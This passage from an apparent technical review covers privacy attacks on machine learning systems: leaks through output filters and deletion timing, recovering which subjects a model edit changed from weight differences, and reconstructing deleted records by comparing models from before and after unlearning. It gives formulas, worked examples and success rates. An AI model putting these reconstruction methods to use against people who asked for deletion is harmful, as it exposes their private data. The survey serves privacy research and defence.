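Two experiments used real text for both the familiar and the unfamiliar material. In one, Kalyanapu and colleagues compared descriptions of medical research grants with emails from the energy company Enron, using a tokenizer trained on whichever collection was treated as familiar. They report separating the two with 98% accuracy, but in their detailed results, accuracy for the three smallest models was 67% to 80%, with false-positive rates of 15% to 35%. In the other, they ran an early GPT model on *New York Times* articles from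 before and after its training cutoff in 2019. The 2019 articles caused fewer reads from main memory. However, news vocabulary changes from year to year, and the pandemic would have introduced many new terms, so this result cannot establish that any particular article was in the training data.

The design of the film-review experiment may also have raised its accuracy. The experiment ran 100 reviews and 100 random sequences ten times each, then split the 2,000 measurements into training and test sets for the classifier. If runs of the same text were in both sets, the classifier could have scored well partly by recognising individual texts.

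For language models, Kalyanapu and colleagues treat resemblance to the training data as equivalent to membership. They argue that people care whether a model trained on someone's social security number, regardless of which sentence contained it. This is sensible for some privacy questions, but a deletion request concerns a specific record, and a record can closely resemble the training data without having been part of it.

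### Leaks from filters and preprocessing

*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "privacy side channel" for leaks caused by the components that surround a model in a working service, such as the tokenizer. An attacker can exploit these leaks by sending queries and examining the responses, without physical access or precise measurement. Some of the attacks also require planting examples in the training data.

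Four steps in a machine learning system can leak private information: filtering the training data, preprocessing inputs, filtering the model's outputs, and rejecting suspicious queries. Each can make the treatment of one piece of data depend on another. For example, many developers remove duplicates from the training data, so the presence of one person's image can determine whether a near-identical image stays in. Removing duplicates normally improves privacy because models memorise repeated examples more readily, but this dependence between images creates a new leak.

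Some services use output filters to block any response that repeats training data word for word, so an observer can conclude that a blocked passage was in the training data. Debenedetti and colleagues used this kind of leak to perform nearly perfect membership inference and to determine the exact training cutoff of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. They also showed that a filter could expose private cryptographic keys in a public language model's training set, even if the model had not memorised them. The information came from the filter's copy of the data, so removing the keys from the model's weights would not have stopped the leak.

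These leaks have little in common with power draw. A refusal is an ordinary output of the service, although nobody intended it to reveal whether an example was in the training data. Debenedetti and colleagues compare these leaks to attacks on secure encryption that exploit error messages from the surrounding software, which cryptographers also count as side channels.

### Does the timing of a deletion reveal anything?

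Some unlearning methods take far longer for some records than for others. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022), in *Hard to Forget*, examined a method by Guo and colleagues for linear models, which are much simpler than neural networks. For each deletion, the method makes a quick approximate correction to the weights and updates β, an upper limit on the error that has built up so far:

β_new = β_old + γ · ‖X‖ · ‖Δθ‖ · ‖XΔθ‖

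Here Δθ is the correction to the weights, X is the table of remaining training data, γ is a constant that depends on the loss function, and the double bars denote the size of a vector or matrix. When β passes a fixed threshold, the method retrains the model from scratch and resets β to zero. Retraining takes about a thousand times as long as a quick correction. A record whose removal changes the weights a lot adds more to β and so brings the next retraining closer.

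Marchant and colleagues showed that users could sabotage unlearning by submitting training data designed to trigger retraining when they later asked for its deletion, which would cancel much of the time saved. For this reason, they warn against running times that depend on the data, but they don't consider whether those times reveal anything about the deleted record. Timing attacks on ciphers rely on the same kind of dependence. But β accumulates over many deletions, so a long run may be due mostly to earlier requests.

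The order in which a server handles requests can also affect privacy. *ERASER* (Hu, Ni and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that receives deletion requests while its model is answering queries. If the company carries out every deletion immediately, users wait for their answers, and someone who keeps submitting deletion requests could block the service entirely. If it answers queries first, the old model stays in use, and the data awaiting deletion remains exposed to membership inference.

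Their solution uses a form of exact unlearning that divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and combines the models' answers. When the server can establish that the pending deletions would not change the combined answer to a query, it can answer at once and postpone the deletions without additional risk to the people who requested them. In tests, this reduced waiting times by up to 99%. Hu and colleagues treat the delays as a problem of service quality. Users might also infer from a delay that a deletion was in progress, but they could not infer which record it concerned.

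Thakur, Gupta and colleagues (2026) state in *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* that the timing and resource consumption of deletion requests "do not leak information about the data being forgotten". They report no experiment that tests this. Elsewhere they say that a limit on their method's approximation error deals with the problem, but that limit applies to the difference between two sets of weights, not to how long the computation takes.

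The claim that timing reveals nothing is an assumption, and it conflicts with the design of the method. The method does a slow calculation for the first record, then handles similar records by rescaling the earlier correction. On a set of Californian housing data, the slow calculation took 169.54 milliseconds per record and the shortcut took 2.07, a factor of about 82. If a server used the shortcut for some requests and the full calculation for others, the running time would depend on whether a record resembled one it had already deleted. This does not establish that an outsider could measure the difference or identify a record from it.

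Marchant, Hu, and Thakur and colleagues treat running time as something to reduce, and none of them measured what an observer could learn from it. The experiments with AMX, power traces and performance counters recorded models while they answered queries, not while a developer edited them or deleted data. Those results do not apply directly to deletion, partly because an observer can submit the same query many times, whereas a developer normally deletes a record only once. Sanjaya and Mishra, for example, averaged five runs for every image.

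## What does a model edit leave in the weights?

An outsider has little chance to time an edit, but the edited weights remain available for as long as anyone keeps a copy. With the most widely used editing methods, subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives a low-rank matrix, and the key vectors of the edited subjects determine the directions of its rows. Someone who has both sets of weights and a list of possible names can use these directions to work out whose facts the developer changed. The difference doesn't contain the old answers, so they have to query the old model to get those.

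### Finding where a model stores a fact

Researchers call these methods "locate-then-edit". The locating step comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which introduced ROME. Meng, Bau and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, the beginnings of 1,000 factual statements, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They ran the model on each one normally and saved all its internal activations. Then they ran it again with random noise added to the subject's name, which usually spoiled the answer. They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring one of the saved activations. If restoring a single activation brings back "Seattle", that activation must matter for recalling the fact.

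The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and little came from the attention layers, which move information between tokens. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

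Each feed-forward layer has two weight matrices. The first produces the key vector k, and locate-then-edit methods change only the second, W.

### ROME's formula

ROME needs a key and a new value before it can change any weights. To get the key, Meng and colleagues put the subject's name after each of 50 short random texts and average the resulting activations. For the value, they search for a vector v\* that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces the layer's normal output. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues a phrase such as "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing.

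The update then follows from a formula:

ΔW = r (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀ k), where r = v\* − Wk

The residual r is the difference between the desired output v\* and the layer's current output. C is a square matrix that summarises the key vectors of ordinary text. Meng and colleagues estimate it from a sample of Wikipedia. The numerator is a column multiplied by a row, so the update has rank one, and the denominator is a number that sets its size. Multiplying ΔW by k gives exactly r, so the edited layer produces v\*.

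C limits the damage to other facts. Many subjects share features, and an update that responded strongly to those features would change the model's answers about all of those subjects. Multiplying by C⁻¹ reduces the weight of the directions that ordinary keys use most, so the update responds mainly to what is unusual about this subject. ROME's formula gives the matrix with the smallest squared error on the existing keys among all those that produce the new output exactly.

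### A worked example

The arithmetic is easiest to follow if C is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere and leaves any vector unchanged. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*, write ROME's update in this simpler form:

ΔW = r kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Suppose W is also the identity, with two rows and two columns. The subject's key is k = (1, 2), so the layer's current output is Wk = (1, 2). The editor wants the output to be (6, 2). The residual is therefore (6, 2) − (1, 2) = (5, 0), and kᵀk is 1² + 2² = 5. Multiplying the column (5, 0) by the row (1, 2) gives a matrix with the rows (5, 10) and (0, 0). Dividing by 5 gives the update:

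ΔW = [[1, 2], [0, 0]]

The edited matrix is [[2, 2], [0, 1]]. Its output for the key (1, 2) is (2 + 4, 0 + 2) = (6, 2), as the editor wanted.

Anyone who subtracts the old matrix from the new one gets a single nonzero row, (1, 2), which is the subject's key. In general, the difference reveals only the key's direction. If the target had been (11, 2), the row would have been (2, 4), which points in the same direction but is twice as long.

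The example also shows why an edit can affect other subjects. A subject with the key (2, −1) keeps its old output because its key is at right angles to the edited subject's key (1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0). The key (1, 0) is not at right angles to the edited subject's key, so the output for that subject changes from (1, 0) to (2, 0).

### Editing thousands of facts

ROME edits one fact at a time, and its side effects accumulate with each edit. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, applied it 10,000 times in a row to GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. Afterwards, the model gave the new answer for only 21% of the edited facts, and its accuracy on unrelated facts had fallen from 27% to 0.9%.

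Their own method, MEMIT, edits all the facts together. It puts the subjects' keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K and the residuals as the columns of a matrix R, and computes

ΔW = R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

ROME requires the exact new output, whereas MEMIT balances errors on the new facts against errors on the old ones. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six in GPT-J. After 10,000 edits, the model gave the new answer for 96.7% of the edited facts, and its accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6%, almost the same as before.

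MEMIT works less well when a developer makes many batches of edits one after another. *AlphaEdit*, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), addresses this by restricting updates to directions that the keys of other facts hardly use. The method takes the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and computes a matrix P that removes from any vector the directions in which those keys vary noticeably. For a first batch of edits, the update is

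ΔW = R Kᵀ P (K Kᵀ P + I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. Because of P, the update has almost no effect on the sampled keys. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3, in batches of 100. The edited model preferred the new answer to the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT.

Suresh and Hariharan repeated this experiment and got 99.3%. They also found that performance was stable up to 3,000 edits but declined after about 5,000, and that the method's advantage was uneven on newer models. Even at 2,000 edits, the model preferred the correct answer on closely related facts only 69% of the time, down from 89%, though the edits should not have affected those facts. P protects only the keys in the sample, which leaves out many of the facts stored in the model.

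### Why the keys remain visible

ROME's formula contains the key almost openly, but MEMIT's mixes the keys of many subjects with C and with residuals that an outsider doesn't know. Sun and colleagues proved that the keys still leave a recognisable pattern. They rewrite MEMIT's update with a standard identity for inverting matrices and then multiply it by C:

ΔW C = [R (I + KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹] Kᵀ

The rows of Kᵀ are the edited subjects' key vectors. Multiplying Kᵀ on the left by any matrix produces rows that are weighted sums of these keys, so every row of ΔW C is such a sum, whatever the unknown residuals are. This gives the theorem's result that the row space of ΔW C, the set of all weighted sums of its rows, lies within the space spanned by the edited subjects' keys.

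Multiplying the update by C recovers the key's direction, as a small change to the worked example shows. Suppose ordinary keys tend to have large second entries, so that C is [[1, 0], [0, 4]]. The key is still (1, 2) and the residual is still (5, 0). ROME's formula now gives an update whose nonzero row is (2.5, 1.25), which is a multiple of (2, 1) rather than of the key. Multiplying this row by C gives (2.5, 5), which is a multiple of (1, 2).

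If the keys are linearly independent (none is a linear combination of the others) and so are the residuals, then the two spaces are identical and the rank of the update equals the number of edited facts. Both conditions are likely to hold for a hundred edits, since the vectors have thousands of entries. AlphaEdit's update reveals slightly less, only the part of each key that remains after multiplication by P, but in practice this is enough to identify most subjects.

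For a single edit, the space is a line that gives the key's direction. For a hundred edits, it has a hundred dimensions, and countless other sets of a hundred vectors would span it, so knowing the space isn't enough to recover the individual keys. Even an exact key is only a long list of numbers that doesn't include the subject's name. An observer can find the name only by computing the keys of possible subjects and checking which ones fit the space, which is why the candidate pool is necessary.

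The check can be very selective because the space it uses is a small part of the full vector space. In 10,000 dimensions, a random vector has on average only 1% of its squared length inside a given 100-dimensional space, while an edited subject's key lies almost entirely inside the space used for the check. Real keys aren't random, and similar subjects may have similar keys, so Sun and colleagues assume that the edited subjects' keys are sufficiently different from those of the rest of the pool. Under that assumption, they prove that the edited subjects always rank highest.

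An outsider also doesn't know the exact sentence that the editor used, but the wording has a limited effect on the key because the editor takes the key at the end of the subject's name. GPT-style models process text from left to right, so the words after the name can't affect the key. The words before it can, but Sun and colleagues found that the keys for one subject were very similar across ten different sentences. Because the key varies so little with the sentence, it also contains little information about which fact the developer changed, so the row space can point to Alice but can't show whether the edit changed her phone number or her birthplace.

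### How often the attack recovers an edit

Sun and colleagues used this theorem to build an attack called KSTER, which ranks candidate subjects by how well their keys fit the recovered space. For each subject it selects, KSTER then ranks candidate questions by how much more certain the model became of its answer after the edit.

They tested KSTER on GPT-J, Llama 3 (8 billion weights) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion), editing each model with MEMIT and AlphaEdit in batches of 10, 50 and 100 facts. The facts came from two standard datasets, CounterFact and zsRE. CounterFact replaces true statements with false ones, for example by moving a landmark to another city, and zsRE consists of questions and answers. The candidate pool contained 1,000 question templates and the subjects of the first 2,000 entries in the dataset. The researchers had also drawn the edits from those entries.

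The main measure was recall, the share of edited subjects that appeared among the top N candidates when there were N edits. With access to the weights, recall was between 0.93 and 1.00 for every combination of model, dataset, editor and batch size. Picking 100 names at random from 2,000 would give a recall of 0.05. Since the attack returns exactly as many names as there were edits, a recall of 0.95 on 100 edits also means that five of the names are wrong.

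For comparison, Sun and colleagues tested a grey-box attacker, who picks the subjects whose output probabilities changed most. The results below are for batches of 100. The recall columns cover both editors and both datasets. The last two columns give the share of old answers recovered after MEMIT edits, first for CounterFact and then for zsRE.

| Model | Subject recall with the weights | Subject recall with outputs only | Old answer at first guess | Old answer within 20 guesses |
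|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 0.95–0.99 | 0.86–0.96 | 0.35 / 0.28 | 0.78 / 0.62 |
| Llama 3 | 0.99 | 0.43–0.69 | 0.32 / 0.07 | 0.74 / 0.42 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.94–0.99 | 0.51–0.59 | 0.33 / 0.25 | 0.81 / 0.65 |

The paper's summary of these results gives the white-box range as 0.94 to 1.00 and the grey-box range at 100 edits as 0.43 to 0.55, but the second range fits only the AlphaEdit results for Llama and Qwen. On GPT-J, the grey-box attacker found at least 86% of the subjects without seeing any weights.

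Access to the weights also added little for single edits. With ROME, the white-box attack identified the subject every time, and the grey-box attack did so in every setting except Qwen on zsRE, where its recall was 0.80. Each figure is an average over five runs with one edit each, so the difference is one failure. A single edit changes one subject's answers much more than the others', and an observer can see this without the weights. With a hundred edits, the effects on the outputs overlap, but the keys still span a space that the observer can recover from the weights.

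Finding the right question was harder than finding the subject. For batches of 100 edits with MEMIT, the top-ranked template was correct for 47% to 51% of CounterFact edits but only 8% to 33% of zsRE edits. The correct template was in the top 20 for 94% to 99% of CounterFact edits and 55% to 83% of zsRE edits. This part of the attack uses the models' outputs, not the weight update. A simpler method uses only the edited model and picks the question it answers most confidently. Its first guess was right for 31% to 37% of CounterFact edits, and its top-20 results were almost as good as KSTER's. Much of the information about the question therefore comes from the edited model's unusual confidence.

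Some failures have an understandable cause. One edit concerned where the metal band Anaal Nathrakh was created. The correct template ranked 17th, behind templates such as one about the location of a subject's headquarters. The edit had made the model more confident about places connected with the band in general, as if the band were a company. In a smaller group of cases, the edit made the model less confident in its answer, and the correct template ranked near the bottom.

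### What the attacker has to know

KSTER requires the two snapshots, the matrix C, the editing method and its settings, and a pool containing the right answer. Some of these requirements are much harder to meet than others.

The matrix C is the easiest to obtain. It describes ordinary text and contains no information about the edit, so anyone with the old model can estimate it. The researchers normally used 100,000 Wikipedia samples, but against MEMIT the attack worked about as well with 100, and text from other collections worked equally well.

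An outsider will usually have both snapshots only if the developer published them, and the difference between them must consist of the edit. Sun and colleagues tested up to ten successive batches of 100 edits with only the first and last versions available, and recall stayed between 0.94 and 1.00. This is less impressive than it looks if the pool still contained 2,000 subjects, because naming 1,000 of them at random would find half of the edited ones. If the developer also trained the model on new data between releases, that training would contribute to the difference, and the theorem would no longer describe all of it.

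The attacker's formula depends on the editing method: it multiplies by C for MEMIT but uses P for AlphaEdit. The theorem doesn't cover a developer who removes a fact by ordinary training. Sun and colleagues also propose a defence, subspace camouflage, in which the developer deliberately alters the update formula by mixing in the keys of unrelated subjects.

The size of the subject pool mattered little. With a pool of ten million names from the film database IMDb, recall for 100 MEMIT edits was still 0.93 to 0.97. An attacker who suspects that the edit concerns a person could therefore use a very long list of names. When the pool of templates grew from 1,000 to 10,000, top-20 recall fell by no more than two percentage points on CounterFact, but for Qwen on zsRE it fell from 0.63 to 0.52.

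A more serious problem is that the pool may not contain the right answer. KSTER always names as many subjects as there were edits, so if Alice isn't in the pool, it will name somebody else. The published recall figures don't measure how often this would happen in practice, because the pool always contained every edited subject and template. A list of public figures is easy to compile, but people who ask a company to delete their data are often private individuals, and the fact they want removed may not fit a common template. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that relying on predefined pools is a limitation.

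### Where the old answer comes from

The weight update doesn't determine the model's original output. In the worked example, the editor changed an output from (1, 2) to (6, 2). With a different original matrix, the same key could have had the output (0, 2), and changing that to (5, 2) would have produced the same update. The update depends on the difference between the new output and the old one, and many pairs of outputs have the same difference.

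KSTER recovers the old answer by asking the old model the likely question, which anyone with that snapshot could have done before the edit. The update makes this much quicker by narrowing down the questions. A pool of 2,000 subjects and 1,000 templates allows two million questions, and asking them all would not show which answers the developer wanted to remove. The attack uses the update to pick 100 subjects and 20 templates for each, leaving 2,000 questions that include most of the relevant ones.

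Identifying the exact question is neither necessary nor sufficient for recovering the old answer. For Qwen on zsRE, the top-ranked template was correct for 8% of edits, yet the first guess at the old answer was right for 25%, presumably because different questions can have the same answer. For Llama on the same dataset, the template was correct for 33% of edits and the answer for only 7%. The old model must also have learned the fact. CounterFact contains well-known facts, which a model is more likely to have learned than one person's phone number.

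An attacker who already knows the question may not need the old model. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2024) used editing methods such as ROME to delete facts from GPT-J, then looked for the answers in the edited model's intermediate layers. In 38% of cases, the deleted answer was among 20 extracted candidates. Rephrasing the question and sampling the model's answers worked in 29% of cases, without access to the weights. Sun and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the original question, but their own attacker needs the old weights.

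These traces exist because the edit leaves much of the original knowledge in place. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) studied ROME and MEMIT edits in three models. For each combination of model and method, they trained one mask, a fixed set of weights to set to zero, covering 4.5% to 15.3% of the edited layer. Applying the mask made the models prefer the original answer again for 82% to 90% of the edits used to train it and 68% to 82% of held-out edits. No mask could do this if the original answers were gone. Holmov and colleagues found that the edited layer produces an unusually strong signal that gets too much attention in later layers, which suppresses the old answer without erasing it. The new answer is so prominent that Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, could usually name it from the edited weights alone.

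## What do the models before and after unlearning reveal about the deleted data?

An observer who has the models from before and after unlearning can often work out which record the developer deleted. In experiments on language models with up to 13 billion weights, researchers recovered most of the deleted texts word for word. Some of these attacks work even if the developer retrained the model from scratch without the deleted data, because the old model still contains it and comparing the two models helps the observer find it.

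One training record among thousands has only a small effect on a model's answers, and an observer with a single model can rarely separate that effect from those of the other records. But the models before and after a deletion share nearly all their training data, so comparing them mostly cancels out the influence of the shared data. Much of the remaining difference is due to the deleted records. The cancellation is incomplete for neural networks because retraining is partly random.

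The developer faces a dilemma because effective unlearning changes the model's answers, and attackers use that change to learn about the deleted data (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, *CRFU*, 2025). *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) explains that a difference large enough to prove a deletion is also large enough to expose the deleted record to users who can see that difference.

### Comparing two language models

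Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, were mainly concerned with models such as the predictive keyboards on phones. When the maker of a keyboard deletes someone's messages and retrains, some users will still have the old version. The attacker in this study can give both versions any text and see the probability of every possible next word, but cannot see the weights. For a phrase of n words t₁ … tₙ, they calculate

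score = Σᵢ [ p_with(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) − p_without(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) ]

where p_with comes from the model that trained on the private text and p_without from the one that did not. Each term is at most 1, so a five-word phrase can score at most 5. To find high-scoring phrases, the attacker builds them one word at a time and keeps only the most promising beginnings.

The researchers first planted artificial phrases, such as "NASA used deadly carbon devices", in the training data. In most of their tests, the planted phrase scored higher than any other phrase the search found. Phrases with unusual words were much easier to detect. When the researchers planted five copies among about 20 million words of Reddit comments, a phrase made entirely of rare words scored 2.83, while one that mixed rare and common words scored 0.23.

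They also trained one model on the Reddit comments alone and another on the same comments plus messages from a newsgroup about Middle Eastern politics. Given the word "Turkey", the search ranked "Turkey searched an American plane" second, although the phrase occurred only six times in the messages. A search using only the second model did not rank it in the top 10,000. These experiments added text rather than deleting it, but the order makes no difference to an attacker who has both models.

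An attacker who doesn't know what to look for learns less. Without the first word, the search didn't find the sentence about the plane. Some phrases it found, such as "partition of northern Israel", weren't in the messages, though "shelling of northern Israel" was. Such results reveal the topic of the private text more reliably than its exact wording.

### Which record did the developer delete?

Membership inference with two models starts from a record that the attacker already has. In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, the attacker tries to infer whether the developer deleted this record or never had it. The attacker trains their own models on similar data, deletes records from them, and saves the outputs from before and after. They then train a classifier on these examples to learn how a deletion typically changes the outputs. In the main experiments, the developer deleted a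 single record from a training set of 5,000 and retrained from scratch.

The results below are AUCs, where random guessing scores 0.5. They compare ordinary membership inference, which uses only the original model, with the attack that uses the models from before and after unlearning.

| Type of model | Training data | Original model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Income records | 0.50 | 0.88 |
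| Logistic regression | Instagram data from New York | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| DenseNet (large image network) | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Small image network | Handwritten digits | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Five-layer neural network | Income records | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The decision tree and the logistic regression model appeared safe until the developer deleted data. Deleting one record can change a decision tree's branches, which makes the record's effect easy to see. Neural networks that performed about as well on new data as on their training data revealed almost nothing, so the paper's conclusion that the attack is fairly independent of overfitting doesn't hold for neural networks.

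Deletion inference is slightly different, because both candidate records were in the original training data. Gao and colleagues define it as a game, much as cryptographers define the security of a cipher. A referee picks two training records at random and shows them to the attacker, who can then query the original model as often as they like. The referee tosses a coin to choose one of the two records, and the developer retrains the model without it. The attacker can now query only the new model, but may use any answers they kept from the old one. The attacker wins if they name the deleted record.

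Their attack picks the record on which the model got worse. For each candidate, the attacker computes

δ = loss on the record after deletion − loss on the record before deletion

and names the record with the larger δ. Gao and colleagues prove that this makes sense if training always finds the model with the lowest total loss. The new model minimises the loss on the remaining records, so their total loss cannot rise. The loss on the deleted record must rise by at least as much as the total for the others falls. Otherwise, the new model would have had a lower loss on the original data than the old model, which was supposed to be the best possible.

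On two small data sets, about house prices and diabetes, the attack won 99.8% of games against linear regression and all of them against decision trees. Against neural networks, it won 80% and 72%. Against neural networks that sort records into classes, its success rate ranged from 54% to 93%. All these data sets had between 150 and 5,000 records, so each record had far more influence than it would in a large commercial model.

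For some very simple models, Gao and colleagues could reconstruct the deleted record without a list of candidates. They recovered complete sentences from language models that predict each word from only the previous one or two.

### Recovering a record from the weights

With approximate unlearning, the weight update may be close to the gradient of the deleted data. A common unlearning method, gradient ascent, reverses the direction of an ordinary training step and so increases the loss on the forget set. After one such step,

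θ_after − θ_before = η · ∇L(forget set)

where θ stands for all the weights. Subtracting the snapshots therefore gives the gradient of the deleted data, apart from the unknown factor η. Most methods take many steps, and some also train on retained data to limit the damage, so in practice the difference is only an estimate of this gradient.

*Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used this estimate to reconstruct deleted images. The attacker is a company that hosts a model for its developer and so receives the weights of both versions. The attacker starts with an arbitrary image, computes the gradient it would produce in the old model, and adjusts the image until this gradient points in nearly the same direction as the weight difference. The attacker matches only the direction because η is unknown, and favours smooth images because most photographs are smooth.

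The researchers tested this after retraining and after a single step of approximate unlearning, with one deleted image at a time. Some reconstructions differed considerably from the original pixel by pixel but still showed an identifiable object. The experimental design helped the attacker, however. The researchers trained each network on 80% of the data, which they treated as public, and then briefly on the private 20%. In the main test, this second stage was a single pass, which left little opportunity for training on the private images to change the weights in complicated ways.

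A user who sees only the outputs can't use this method but may be able to infer the class of the deleted images. Before the deletion, the user prepares about ten images per class, each of which the old model assigns to its class with high confidence. Afterwards, they submit the same images to the new model. The class with the largest drop in confidence is probably the one that lost training data.

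Simple models can reveal a deleted record even more directly. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, proved that for linear regression

C (β_before − β_after) = α x

Here β is the list of the model's weights, x is the deleted record, α is a single number, and C is a matrix that summarises the training records. As with model edits, multiplying the weight difference by C recovers a direction that the update distorted.

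Suppose a company predicts bonuses from years of service. Four employees with 0, 1, 2 and 3 years have bonuses of 0, 1, 2 and 7 thousand dollars. The best-fitting line is

bonus = 2.2 × years − 0.8

The fourth employee asks for deletion, and the company retrains on the other three. Their bonuses fit the line "bonus = years" exactly, so the weights change from (2.2, −0.8) to (1, 0), a difference of (1.2, −0.8). The matrix C contains the sum of the squared years of service (14), the sum of the years (6) and the number of employees (4):

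C = [[14, 6], [6, 4]]

Multiplying it by the difference gives

(14 × 1.2 − 6 × 0.8, 6 × 1.2 − 4 × 0.8) = (12, 4)

The second entry corresponds to the model's constant term, which has the value 1 for every employee. Dividing by 4 therefore gives (3, 1), so the deleted employee had three years of service. In this case, the factor α = 4 is also the amount by which the real bonus exceeds the new model's prediction. The new model predicts 3 for this employee, so the bonus was 7.

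A real attacker wouldn't have C, which depends on the private records. Bertran and colleagues estimate it from other people's data drawn from the same population. They tested the method and its extensions on three collections of small images, deleting each training image in turn and fully retraining the model. Their reconstructions were closer to the deleted images than either the average public image or the public image whose prediction had changed most.

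These models are so exposed because their training involves no randomness. Regularised linear regression has exactly one best solution for a given set of records, so the deleted record accounts for the entire difference between the two versions. The original model alone revealed very little. On a linear model of American incomes, ordinary membership inference did hardly better than guessing. Someone in such a model's training data might therefore have been safer if they had never asked for deletion.

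For other kinds of model, Bertran and colleagues derive an approximation:

n H (β_before − β_after) ≈ −∇ℓ(x, y)

where n is the number of records, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on the deleted record, and H describes the curvature of the average loss. This extends the idea beyond linear models, but it assumes that both versions are at the bottom of the same valley in the loss. Two neural networks trained from different random starting points usually aren't.

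### Extracting text after exact unlearning

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Breaking the Gold Standard* that a language model retrained without a text can almost never recite it. They also showed that comparing the retrained model with the original makes the text easier to extract than using the original alone.

They began with two public language models, Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 (7 billion weights), and trained each further on a data set for two or three passes. To simulate exact unlearning, they repeated this training from the original public model without 10% of the data. The deletion was exact for the added data, although they did not retrain the public models. The attacker knows the beginning of each deleted text, usually the first half, and sees both models' probabilities for the next token.

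The attack exaggerates the difference between the two models:

log q = log p_new + w (log p_old − log p_new)

Here p_old and p_new are the probabilities from the old and new models, and w is greater than 1. The attacker continues the text with the token that has the highest q, ignoring tokens to which the old model assigns extremely low probability.

Suppose the next word in the deleted record is "asthma". The old model gives it a probability of 0.3 and gives "diabetes" 0.4, so on its own it would produce "diabetes". The new model gives "asthma" 0.1 and "diabetes" 0.5. With w = 2, the score q is proportional to p_old² / p_new, which is 0.9 for "asthma" and 0.32 for "diabetes". The attacker chooses "asthma" because its probability fell sharply when the developer deleted the record.

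The table shows how often each approach exactly reproduced the rest of a deleted text. MUSE contains BBC news articles, TOFU contains questions about invented authors, and WMDP, as used here, contains biology papers.

| Data set and model | New model only | Old model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE, Llama 2 | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
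| TOFU, Llama 2 | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| WMDP, Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| WMDP, Llama 2 | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

The new model met the guarantee of exact unlearning. The old model had already leaked many of the texts, and this leakage accounts for most of the attack's success for Llama 2 on the news articles. But for Phi-1.5, comparing the old and new models more than doubled the number of exact matches on two of the three data sets.

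Wu and colleagues also simulated a hospital's model, using 1,000 artificial patient records and deleting 100 of them. An attacker who knew details such as a patient's name, date of birth and date of visit could extract 14% of the deleted records exactly from the old model alone, 21% by using both models together and none from the new model alone.

The definition of exact unlearning covers only the new model, not what an observer can learn from the old and new models together. Even perfect deletion therefore does not hide the deleted data from someone who kept the old model.

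*Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) objects that access to both versions is often unrealistic because developers usually discard the old model after unlearning. This objection is reasonable for a model that never leaves the developer's computers, but much weaker for open-weight models, whose earlier releases the developer can't recall. Wu and colleagues' attack works against a hosted model only if the attacker asked about the right person before the deletion and saved the probabilities.

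### Rebuilding deleted text without knowing how it begins

*TRACE* (2026) removes the need to know the beginning of the text if the attacker has both sets of weights. It says that developers often keep old snapshots for audits or in case an update goes wrong, and calls these snapshots a side channel. The attacker could be an engineer or auditor with permission to see both versions.

The attack first uses the weights to find which words the deleted text contained. A language model reads a token's row in its embedding table only when that token appears in the text. If the developer unlearns by training only on the forget set, the rows for tokens outside that set stay unchanged. The attacker subtracts one model's table from the other's, and the rows that differ give the vocabulary of the deleted text. Some models also use this table to produce their output, which causes every row to change.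 For one of these models, the researchers kept the 6,000 tokens whose rows had changed most.

The attacker then assembles these tokens into sentences. At each step, they prefer sequences with low perplexity under the old model and high perplexity under the new one. Perplexity is low when a model predicts a text well. They first explore many possible beginnings, to avoid finding the same deleted text repeatedly, and then complete them.

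When the developer deleted eight texts at a time from Llama 2 (7 billion weights), the attack recovered between 90% and 96% of them exactly. This held for six approximate unlearning methods and for both invented author profiles and news sentences. A similar search that ranked sentences only by the old model's perplexity recovered between 8% and 38%. So the old model contained the texts, but without the new model the attacker usually couldn't tell them from other plausible sentences.

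In the published success rates, a reconstruction counts as exact if it contains every word of the original in the right order, even if it also contains other words. The search aimed for about twelve distinct texts for every eight deleted ones, and the rates do not count the false ones. An attacker would still have to work out which reconstructions were genuine.

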